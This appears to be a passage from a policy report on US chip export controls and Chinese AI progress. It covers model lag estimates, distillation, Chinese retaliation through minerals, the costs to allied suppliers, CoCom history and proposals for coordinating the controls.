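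Moonshot rated the model more highly, claiming performance comparable to the best American models, according to Chris McGuire in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. DeepSeek estimated in its technical paper that its V4 model was three to six months behind, according to the Council's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

### What a gap in months leaves out

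These comparisons use models that the public can buy or download. American developers often hold back their most capable models for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* would add about two months to the American lead to account for this, though that is the writer's personal estimate.

The estimated lag also depends on which older model counts as equal to the new one. In a discussion under *How far behind are open models*, a reader asked about DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026. It was five months behind if matched with three American models from November 2025, but eight or nine if matched with Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro.

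The American lead can look different when measured in scores rather than months. In September 2026 the browser maker Mozilla put open-weight models three to six months behind, according to Tom's Hardware. By late November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, scored 47. American models had improved quickly in between, but the index had also added tests on which Chinese models did slightly worse. Scores had made the gap look small in April, when Rogelberg (2026) reported in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* that Stanford's annual AI index had found the performance gap nearly closed, although no Chinese model had led Epoch AI's index.

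For some purposes, the gap between Chinese and American models hardly matters. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. Such attacks can harm people with unpatched browsers even if American models are better.

### What Chinese developers say about chips

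Chinese developers complained about shortages of computing power even when their models were doing well. In July 2025 Moonshot's Kimi K2 went straight to the top of the rankings for open models, and a few days later the company acknowledged users' complaints that the model was extremely slow. In January 2026 Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said the gap with America might be widening. At the same conference Justin Lin, then in charge of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less. He said American companies devoted massive computing power to next-generation research, while serving customers took up most of Alibaba's.

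Tang sounded more confident a few months later. When Elon Musk predicted in June that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long", according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

The November rule on remote access changed expectations again. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be late. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company's major releases, now about six months apart, could be more than a year apart if it lost all its computing power abroad.

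Developers have reason to understate the effect of the limits when they are raising money and to overstate it when they have missed a deadline. The statements by Lau and Wu are probably the most reliable of these, because Lau and Wu were giving investors bad news about their own products.

### Customers, factories and the army

In 2025 the chip shortage seems to have worsened service for customers before it held back the best models. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes slow responses, usage limits and dropped connections at Chinese AI companies, and reports that DeepSeek delayed a model to avoid such problems. Publishing a model's weights helps because companies with chips abroad can then run it for users its developer can't serve.

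Companies that only build AI into their products have noticed much less effect. Jia Zijian, who founded an education technology company, told AFP that the November restrictions had barely affected such companies, because few of them train their own models and those that do don't need the most powerful chips. The interview appeared in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* about a week after the rule's release, too early to see the effect of slower model development. Beijing is also encouraging manufacturers to use smaller models that cost less to run.

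There is very little direct evidence of how the limits have affected China's army. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* found research by army-linked organisations on training models with the outputs of American ones. Some researchers looked for ways to keep the American company from noticing, and the goal in at least one paper was to hide where the resulting model came from. This research shows an interest in American models, but not how many chips the army has or that a shortage has delayed any weapon or intelligence system. If the army mostly uses civilian models, as its purchases of DeepSeek's suggest, it will be about as far behind as Chinese companies are.

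### Distillation as a substitute for chips

American developers now use more than half their computing power on methods related to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from the ones that work. Distillation lets another developer train a model on the successful answers without running the failed attempts. In one DeepSeek experiment, training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

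Leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, even counting rented chips. Based on how models have improved with computing power in the past, IFP estimates that this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. It thinks distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months, leaving a gap close to the one Epoch AI measured.

If each doubling of computing power is worth the same number of months, the relationship is:

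**lead in months = 13 × log(American ÷ Chinese computing power) ÷ log(16)**

A lead of 6.5 months corresponds to a ratio of four instead of 16. Distillation would then help Chinese developers as much as quadrupling their computing power. This estimate is rough at best, because IFP had little evidence about the effect of distillation. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, similarly thinks a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation.

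American companies say Chinese companies have copied their models on a very large scale. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, and ChinaTalk attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. The same month, US authorities accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

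China rejected the accusation. Its officials had told the Commerce Department in July that distillation was a standard technique, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) had called distillation a widely accepted industry technique in May. Moonshot told Chinese media that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to its architecture. The White House says Moonshot used distilled data and trained the model on banned American chips in Thailand.

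The Chinese officials are right that distillation is common and generally legal, but their reply doesn't address whether these companies broke the American developers' terms of use or hid who they were. Whether the copying was allowed doesn't matter for measuring the effect of the chip limits, because copied answers improve a model either way.

Some Chinese developers think distillation is a bad long-term strategy. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, Chinese media paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. The Information reported that the motive was instead fear of the White House.

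### Why cause is hard to establish

The effect of the limits depends on how good Chinese models would be without them. The formula above can give a very rough range for that effect. If the limits only made computing power 60% more expensive, removing them would reduce the American advantage in computing power from 16 times to 10 and the lead from 13 months to about 10.8, so the limits would account for about two months of the lead. If Chinese developers would otherwise have had as much computing power as American ones, the limits would account for all 13. The true figure, before accounting for distillation, is presumably between these two. The conversion into months is also uncertain. At the fourfold yearly improvement that Amodei assumed, making up for a factor of 16 would take two years rather than 13 months.

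The effect is harder to measure because Chinese companies had time to buy chips before the limits tightened. The 2022 controls let Nvidia sell slightly weaker chips to China for another year. Heim writes in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that the December 2024 memory controls leaked to the industry in July, which gave Chinese companies months to stock up. A good Chinese model from 2024 or 2025 may therefore show only that its developer bought chips in time. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to still have large stocks of Nvidia chips.

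Chinese developers have also learned to do more with each chip. DeepSeek has published methods that Western researchers adopted, so the savings helped both sides. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, cited by ChinaTalk, sees little reason to expect developers with few chips to find such improvements faster. If he is right, efficiency explains how Chinese developers keep improving but not why the gap stays small.

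Staffing and pay also affect Chinese AI progress. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025 and that Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. Those differences might exist without chip limits, but she thinks the chip shortage makes Chinese companies less attractive to researchers because they have less freedom to test new ideas there.

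American developers cracked down on distillation at almost the same time as the limits tightened in late 2026, so if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to say how much each change contributed. Anthropic says its new measures against distillation have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects them to find workarounds. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the loss of distilled data to affect updates to existing models first, and the loss of rented chips to affect the large training runs behind new ones.

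Reuters reported on 26 November that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due that month, was late, and a source said the new restrictions could push it into 2027. But the restrictions had taken effect only a week earlier, when most of the training for a November release should have been finished. They probably didn't cause the initial delay, though they may well lengthen it.

### What both sides predicted

In October 2022 Gregory Allen of CSIS described the first controls as an attempt to strangle China's AI industry by cutting off access to advanced chips. If that was the goal, the controls had not achieved it four years later. Moonshot makes the best open-weight model in the world, and Zhipu and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, raised more than US$1 billion on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

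China has begun to replace American chips with its own, as critics predicted. Jensen Huang told the Financial Times in May 2023 that China would build its own chips if it couldn't buy them from the United States, and in 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China. But Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and Chinese developers still depend heavily on American chips that they rent or smuggle.

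In April 2025, Lennart Heim predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, while the United States would keep a large advantage in total computing power. His prediction about computing power has held up well, but he overestimated Chinese models, which have never been less than four months behind on Epoch AI's index. Heim compared AI chips to production lines in a factory. A company with only a few lines can still make an excellent product, but it can't make as many units or sell them as cheaply as a competitor with ten factories.

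## What do the limits cost each partner, and what would keep the three together?

Companies have lost less from the limits than their past sales to China would suggest, because AI chips and memory have been scarce enough to sell elsewhere. China's retaliation against the United States has mattered more politically, and Washington has relaxed several controls in return for minerals. South Korea and Taiwan are giving up Chinese business under rules that Washington can change on its own.

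### What the companies have lost

Nvidia told investors in May 2025 that the new licence requirement for its H20 chip would cost it about US$8 billion of sales in the following quarter. It also took a US$4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. The expected loss of sales equalled about a sixth of the US$46.7 billion in total revenue it went on to report for that quarter.

| Company | What it stopped selling to China | Size of that business |
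|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | H20 chips, April to July 2025 | About US$8 billion in one quarter |
| AMD | MI308 chips, from April 2025 | About US$1.5 billion in 2025, by its own estimate |
| TSMC | Foundry service for Huawei, from September 2020 | About 14% of its 2019 revenue, or US$5 billion |
| Samsung | Loose HBM, from December 2024 | About 20% of its HBM exports |
| SK hynix | Loose HBM, from December 2024 | Very little |

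The table leaves out the orders that TSMC and Samsung suspended in November 2026, whose value isn't public.

Most of these companies replaced the lost business quickly. TSMC lost its second-largest customer in 2020, but its revenue still rose by about 30% that year. When Nvidia stopped shipping licensed chips to China in November 2026, it gave up sales that had brought in US$2.4 billion in the previous quarter. It still expected its total revenue to grow by US$14 billion in the next one, according to *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026). The US$2.4 billion understates what Nvidia could have earned in China, because the Trump administration had refused its request to sell Blackwell chips there. But Beijing also keeps American chips out, and nobody can say exactly how much of the loss each government caused.

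*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, measured the cost to American suppliers more systematically. It compared American companies whose Chinese customers Washington had put under export controls with similar companies whose customers it had not targeted. The affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% more than market movements would predict, an average loss of US$857 million per company and US$130 billion in total. Their profits, bank borrowing and employment fell too. They also dropped Chinese customers that were not under controls, and the study found no sign that they replaced these customers with others in the United States or friendly countries.

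The US$130 billion is the value investors thought the companies had lost, which includes profits expected many years later, so it can't be compared directly with a year's lost sales. The study covers no Taiwanese or Korean suppliers. It also came out before most of the AI boom, so it is better evidence of what controls cost in an ordinary market than of what they cost now. NAND memory prices were already falling in November 2026, and if HBM and AI chip prices followed, lost sales to China would become harder to replace.

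### China's countermeasures

China has retaliated mainly by restricting minerals. The most important are rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, lasers and many kinds of machinery. This table lists the main moves on both sides.

| Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Bans exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | Restricts HBM and adds over 140 entries to the Entity List |
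| April 2025 | Requires licences for seven rare earths | Raises tariffs and restricts the H20 |
| May to July 2025 | Lets more rare earths out | Restricts chip-design software, then lifts the restriction and agrees to license the H20 |
| September and October 2025 | Widens its rare-earth controls | Extends its controls to subsidiaries of listed companies (the Affiliates Rule) |
| November 2025 | Suspends the October controls and the 2024 ban | Suspends the Affiliates Rule |
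| November 2026 | Extends the suspensions to January 2027 | Extends its suspension to January 2027, but restricts remote access |

China imposed its 2024 ban in direct response to American chip controls, but its April 2025 controls followed President Trump's tariffs. Chip limits therefore prompted only part of the retaliation.

China accounts for 99% of the world's low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to American government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). American buyers can get antimony elsewhere at a higher price, but they have almost no other source of new gallium.

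Washington's clearest concession was to suspend the Affiliates Rule, which would have added together the stakes of all listed owners when applying its 50% ownership threshold. A subsidiary owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another would have been restricted even if it was not listed itself. The Federal Register (2025) notice of the suspension set the rule to return automatically after a year, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) has since moved that date to January 2027.

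BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes the arrangement as an exchange in which Beijing suspended its rare-earth restrictions. BIS estimated that the original suspension would save exporters only 245 licence applications in a year. The real effect is probably larger, because many sellers would drop a restricted customer instead of applying.

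The role of minerals in other concessions is less certain. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the return of H20 sales in July 2025 to a deal on rare-earth magnets, but Nvidia had also lobbied hard for those sales. Minerals were also not the only reason for the long pause in Entity List additions.

China has only partly lifted its controls on exports of these minerals. It still requires licences and bans exports to American military users, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the 2025 escalation, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*.

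China's response to the remote-access rule of November 2026 is evidence that this leverage has limits. Its Commerce Ministry said the rule broke an understanding between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures. About a week later, China still extended its own suspension of mineral export controls, though only for two months. Beijing may be saving the countermeasures for January, when most of the truce expires.

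### Pressure on Seoul and Taipei

China has put much less pressure on South Korea and Taiwan over chips than on the United States, perhaps because it sees their controls as American ones. In April 2025 the Korea Economic Daily reported that China had asked Korean companies not to sell products containing Chinese rare earths to American defence companies. The Korean memory factories in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian would be easy targets, but Chinese electronics makers need their chips.

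The Korean government nevertheless fears a backlash from Beijing, so it has said very little publicly about the third-country data-centre and chip projects it is discussing with the United States, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul eyes third-country AI, chip projects through Pax Silica*.

In July 2025, a few weeks after Taiwan restricted Huawei and SMIC, China banned exports of dual-use goods to eight Taiwanese companies and institutes. China linked them to Taiwan's military, so the ban may have been unrelated to chips. Taiwan also has to worry about what Washington might offer Beijing. At the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Xi pressed Trump on Taiwan and warned of setbacks in relations. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group counts the American stance on Taiwan among China's gains from the year's three summits. South Korea faces no comparable risk that the United States will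 bargain over its status.

### Three sellers and one ban

Invented numbers can illustrate the incentive problem. Suppose three suppliers must each decide whether to withhold their goods from China, and a ban works only if all three do. If it works, each supplier gains 12 in security but loses 8 in sales, for a net gain of 4. If one sells while the others withhold, the ban fails. The seller gains 3 by taking its rivals' customers, and the other two each lose 8 with no security benefit. If all three sell, nobody gains or loses.

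Holding is the better choice if the others hold, because 4 is more than 3. It is a terrible choice if they don't. So each supplier has to judge how likely the others are to hold. Call that probability *p*, and assume for simplicity that the other two either both hold or both sell. Holding is then worth 12*p* − 8 on average and selling is worth 3*p*, which gives:

**hold if 12*p* − 8 > 3*p*, that is, if *p* > 8/9**

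A supplier that is 85% sure of its partners should still sell, although all three would be better off if they all held.

If the lone seller gains 6 instead of 3, a supplier does better by selling even when it is certain the others will hold. Trust alone is then not enough, and a penalty for selling, or an equal payment for holding, must make up the difference of 2. The next table shows, for different penalties, how confident a supplier must be that the others will hold.

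| Penalty for selling | Lone seller gains 3 | Lone seller gains 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | More than 89% | Holding never pays |
| 2.5 | More than 61% | More than 92% |
| 5 | More than 33% | More than 50% |
| More than 8 | None | None |

A penalty just above 2 is enough in theory, but only if each supplier is almost certain that the others will keep to the limits. If the penalty exceeds the 8 in lost sales, a supplier should comply whatever it expects the others to do.

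In a boom, the lost sales might cost each partner 2 instead of 8, because other customers would buy the goods, and all three would have a much stronger reason to keep to the ban. But if the ban is worth only 6 to one partner, that partner loses 2 by joining and could gain 3 by selling alone, so it needs a payment of more than 5 to join. The other two gain 4 each, or 8 in total, so together they could afford the payment. Park similarly argues that Washington has to acknowledge and offset the uneven costs of the real controls if it wants allies to keep supporting them.

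Suppliers also face this choice every year, which helps the ban hold. With a lone gain of 6, a seller earns 2 more than a holder in the first year, but if the ban then collapses, the seller loses the 4 it would have earned in each later year. A supplier that expects the ban to last therefore does better by holding, while one that expects Washington to lift it next year anyway does better by selling. American reversals thus weaken the group even before anyone else sells.

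In practice, the United States is the supplier best placed to sell alone, because it can license H200 sales to China while its law restricts TSMC and Samsung.

### CoCom and the Toshiba case

The United States and its Western European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. It met in Paris, had no treaty, and eventually grew to 17 members, including Japan. The members agreed on common lists of controlled goods, and each enforced them under its own law. A member that wanted to sell a listed product needed the consent of all the others.

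This veto directly addressed the problem of one member selling while the others held back. Washington added a penalty in 1951 with the Battle Act, which threatened to end American aid to countries that sold embargoed goods. But members could still ask for exceptions, and in the 1970s the United States asked for more than any other member.

Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half owned by Toshiba, secretly sold computer-controlled milling machines for cutting submarine propellers to a shipyard in Leningrad. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the controllers. The main contract was worth about US$17 million. Better propellers make less noise, so American officials feared that Soviet submarines would become much harder to track. Soviet engineers had already begun to make the submarines quieter before the machines arrived.

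Toshiba Machine had told Japanese officials that the machines were a simpler, permitted type. An employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom at the end of 1985. Toshiba Machine denied the accusation, and Japan accepted the denial until American pressure forced a proper investigation in 1987.

The penalties that followed were severe. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and Japan raised its maximum prison sentence for such exports from three years to five. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and barred its parent company from most federal contracts, both for three years. For a US$17 million sale, this was more than enough to deter anyone who expected to be caught. But if a seller has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, a penalty deters it only as much as a certain penalty a tenth the size. CoCom had no inspectors of its own, and it learned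 of the sale from an informant after the machines had arrived.

CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, also has common lists, but each member decides for itself what to license.

CoCom lasted more than four decades without a treaty, which is an encouraging precedent, but its members sold fairly little to the Soviet bloc and relied on American troops for protection. China, by contrast, is one of the largest customers of nearly every company in today's chip supply chain. The Netherlands and Germany also have less reason to fear the Chinese army than they had to fear the Soviet one.

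### Japan and the Netherlands in 2023

The United States restricted sales of chip-making equipment to China in October 2022, before its main partners had agreed to do the same. For several months, American toolmakers had to hold back sales while their foreign competitors kept selling. Japan and the Netherlands followed with their own restrictions in 2023, after American pressure.

Park writes that some Japanese policymakers and business leaders worried that following Washington would provoke Beijing and hurt companies with many Chinese customers. The Dutch government criticised the American restrictions, then introduced its own and tightened them several times, according to *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026).

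The partners' controls did not fully align. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, American companies may not service advanced equipment in restricted Chinese factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still may, even where they can no longer sell the same machine. Persuasion therefore stopped many new sales, but it didn't make the partners give up income from machines they had already sold. The partners also acted months apart, which gave Chinese companies time to stock up.

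### What holds the group together now

| Means | Status in early December 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff relief | Taiwan has signed an agreement, which is not in force | Washington can still add other tariffs |
| Market access | BIS grants annual licences for Korean factories in China | Washington also uses the licences to seek investment |
| Threat of US jurisdiction | In force | It does little to deter sellers with no American business |
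| Pax Silica | South Korea and nine other countries have signed a declaration | It sets no export limits, and Taiwan did not sign |
| Match Act | Congressional leaders have cleared it for the defence bill | Several allies oppose it |
| Standing suppliers' agreement | Proposal only | Washington would have to limit its own licences |

Tariff relief works like the payment in the example only if a partner keeps it while observing the limits and loses it for breaking them. Article 5.2 of Taiwan's agreement sets roughly that condition. But on 25 November the United States announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners because of their excess manufacturing capacity. A government that can face higher tariffs for unrelated reasons has less to gain from enforcing export controls.

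Market access has a similar problem. Washington has discussed the licences for SK hynix's Dalian factory together with investment in New York, so South Korea can't tell what it must do to keep its access. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule offered trusted allies easier access to American AI chips. That reward was better designed because it depended partly on preventing diversion.

The threat of American jurisdiction is much stronger. For TSMC and Samsung, losing American technology would correspond to a penalty far above 8, so they have reason to comply even if they don't trust anyone else to. This is probably the main reason the limits on foundry service and memory have held. But the penalty doesn't make a partner want the limits, and each new use of it gives foreign companies a reason to look for suppliers outside American control.

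### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a coalition on AI supply chains that the US State Department launched in December 2025. It is meant to combine countries' strengths, such as Korean manufacturing and Australian minerals. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes it as more transactional than earlier American coalitions and less concerned with keeping the most advanced AI within a small group. At least three members have promised money from their sovereign wealth funds.

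Ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. According to the full text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), they agreed that protecting sensitive technologies is a shared task and that they should cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies". They also resolved to set up working groups, including one on supply chains. The declaration doesn't name any product that members must withhold, set a penalty for selling one, or mention China, and a source cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* said that nobody should read too much into it.

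That vagueness probably made it easier for South Korea to sign, and the country also has commercial reasons to stay. The government has drawn up a list of Korean companies that could join American ones in projects abroad. These projects could partly make up for lost Chinese business, but a company could join them while still selling China anything that American law doesn't forbid.

The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June 2026, during a visit to Washington on which its trade minister also lobbied against the Match Act. Membership evidently didn't require the Netherlands and the United States to settle that dispute first, and IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) describes the coalition as a forum in which they can negotiate it.

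### The Match Act

The Match Act would replace some of this diplomacy with a 150-day deadline for allies. The version introduced in April 2026 would ban exports of immersion lithography machines, which SMIC uses to make its 7-nanometre chips, to all of China. It also named five Chinese companies (SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei) whose factories and subsidiaries would face a presumption of denial for equipment, spare parts and servicing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

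Congress has since softened the bill. An early amendment dropped a countrywide ban on one type of etching machine. Eastland reported that in the version congressional leaders cleared in December, foreign companies would need American permission to service restricted machines but would no longer face a complete ban.

The bill's best feature is that it would also bind Washington, because a president could not drop its equipment controls without a new law. Allies would then have less reason to fear giving up sales only for American companies to resume theirs. The bill would also stop Washington from trading those controls for rare earths, which would make the group more stable but leave less to bargain with. But the bill covers only equipment, so it wouldn't limit future licences for the H200.

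The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill goes "way too far" and that his government would ask Washington not to enforce it. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position on 30 November, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, that cites Politico. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on controls instead of having them imposed. He also said Europe's existing controls prevented any leaks, but that doesn't address the American complaint about servicing, which Dutch law allows.

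The threat would probably work on ASML, which needs American components and customers. But an ally that obeys under protest has little reason to report suspicious sales or close the next gap in the controls. The 150 days would also give Chinese companies time to buy machines and spare parts, as they did in 2023.

### A standing suppliers' agreement

In *COCOM's Daughter?* (2022), Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, and Emily Weinstein proposed a successor to CoCom. Under their proposal, a small group of countries that make the key technologies would control exports of them for broader reasons than weapons proliferation. No such agreement exists, and the Pax Silica working groups are the closest thing the partners have to a forum for negotiating one.

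A short agreement would be enough. A common starting date would stop China from stocking up between one country's announcement and another's. Sharing customs records would raise the chance of catching a violator like Toshiba Machine. Payments could go to whoever loses most, which might be Samsung in one year and TSMC in another. South Korea doesn't recognise Taiwan as a state, which complicates a joint agreement, but each government could adopt the same terms in its own rules, or the countries' unofficial representative offices could sign the agreement.

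The harder problem is who decides on exceptions. Under CoCom's rule, Seoul or Taipei could have vetoed the sale of the 879,000 AI chips that Washington approved for China, and no American administration is likely to accept such a veto. Washington might agree to give its partners 30 days' notice before approving a large sale. They could then object, or ask for the same terms for their own companies.

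A stronger version would give them those terms automatically. If Washington licensed an Nvidia chip for a Chinese buyer, TSMC could make a Chinese-designed chip of the same performance for that buyer, and Samsung could supply its memory. In the example, this would reduce the lone seller's gain from 3 to nothing, and the trust each partner needs would fall from 89% to 67%. Every exception would also do much more damage to the limits, because one American licence could reopen all three sources of supply.
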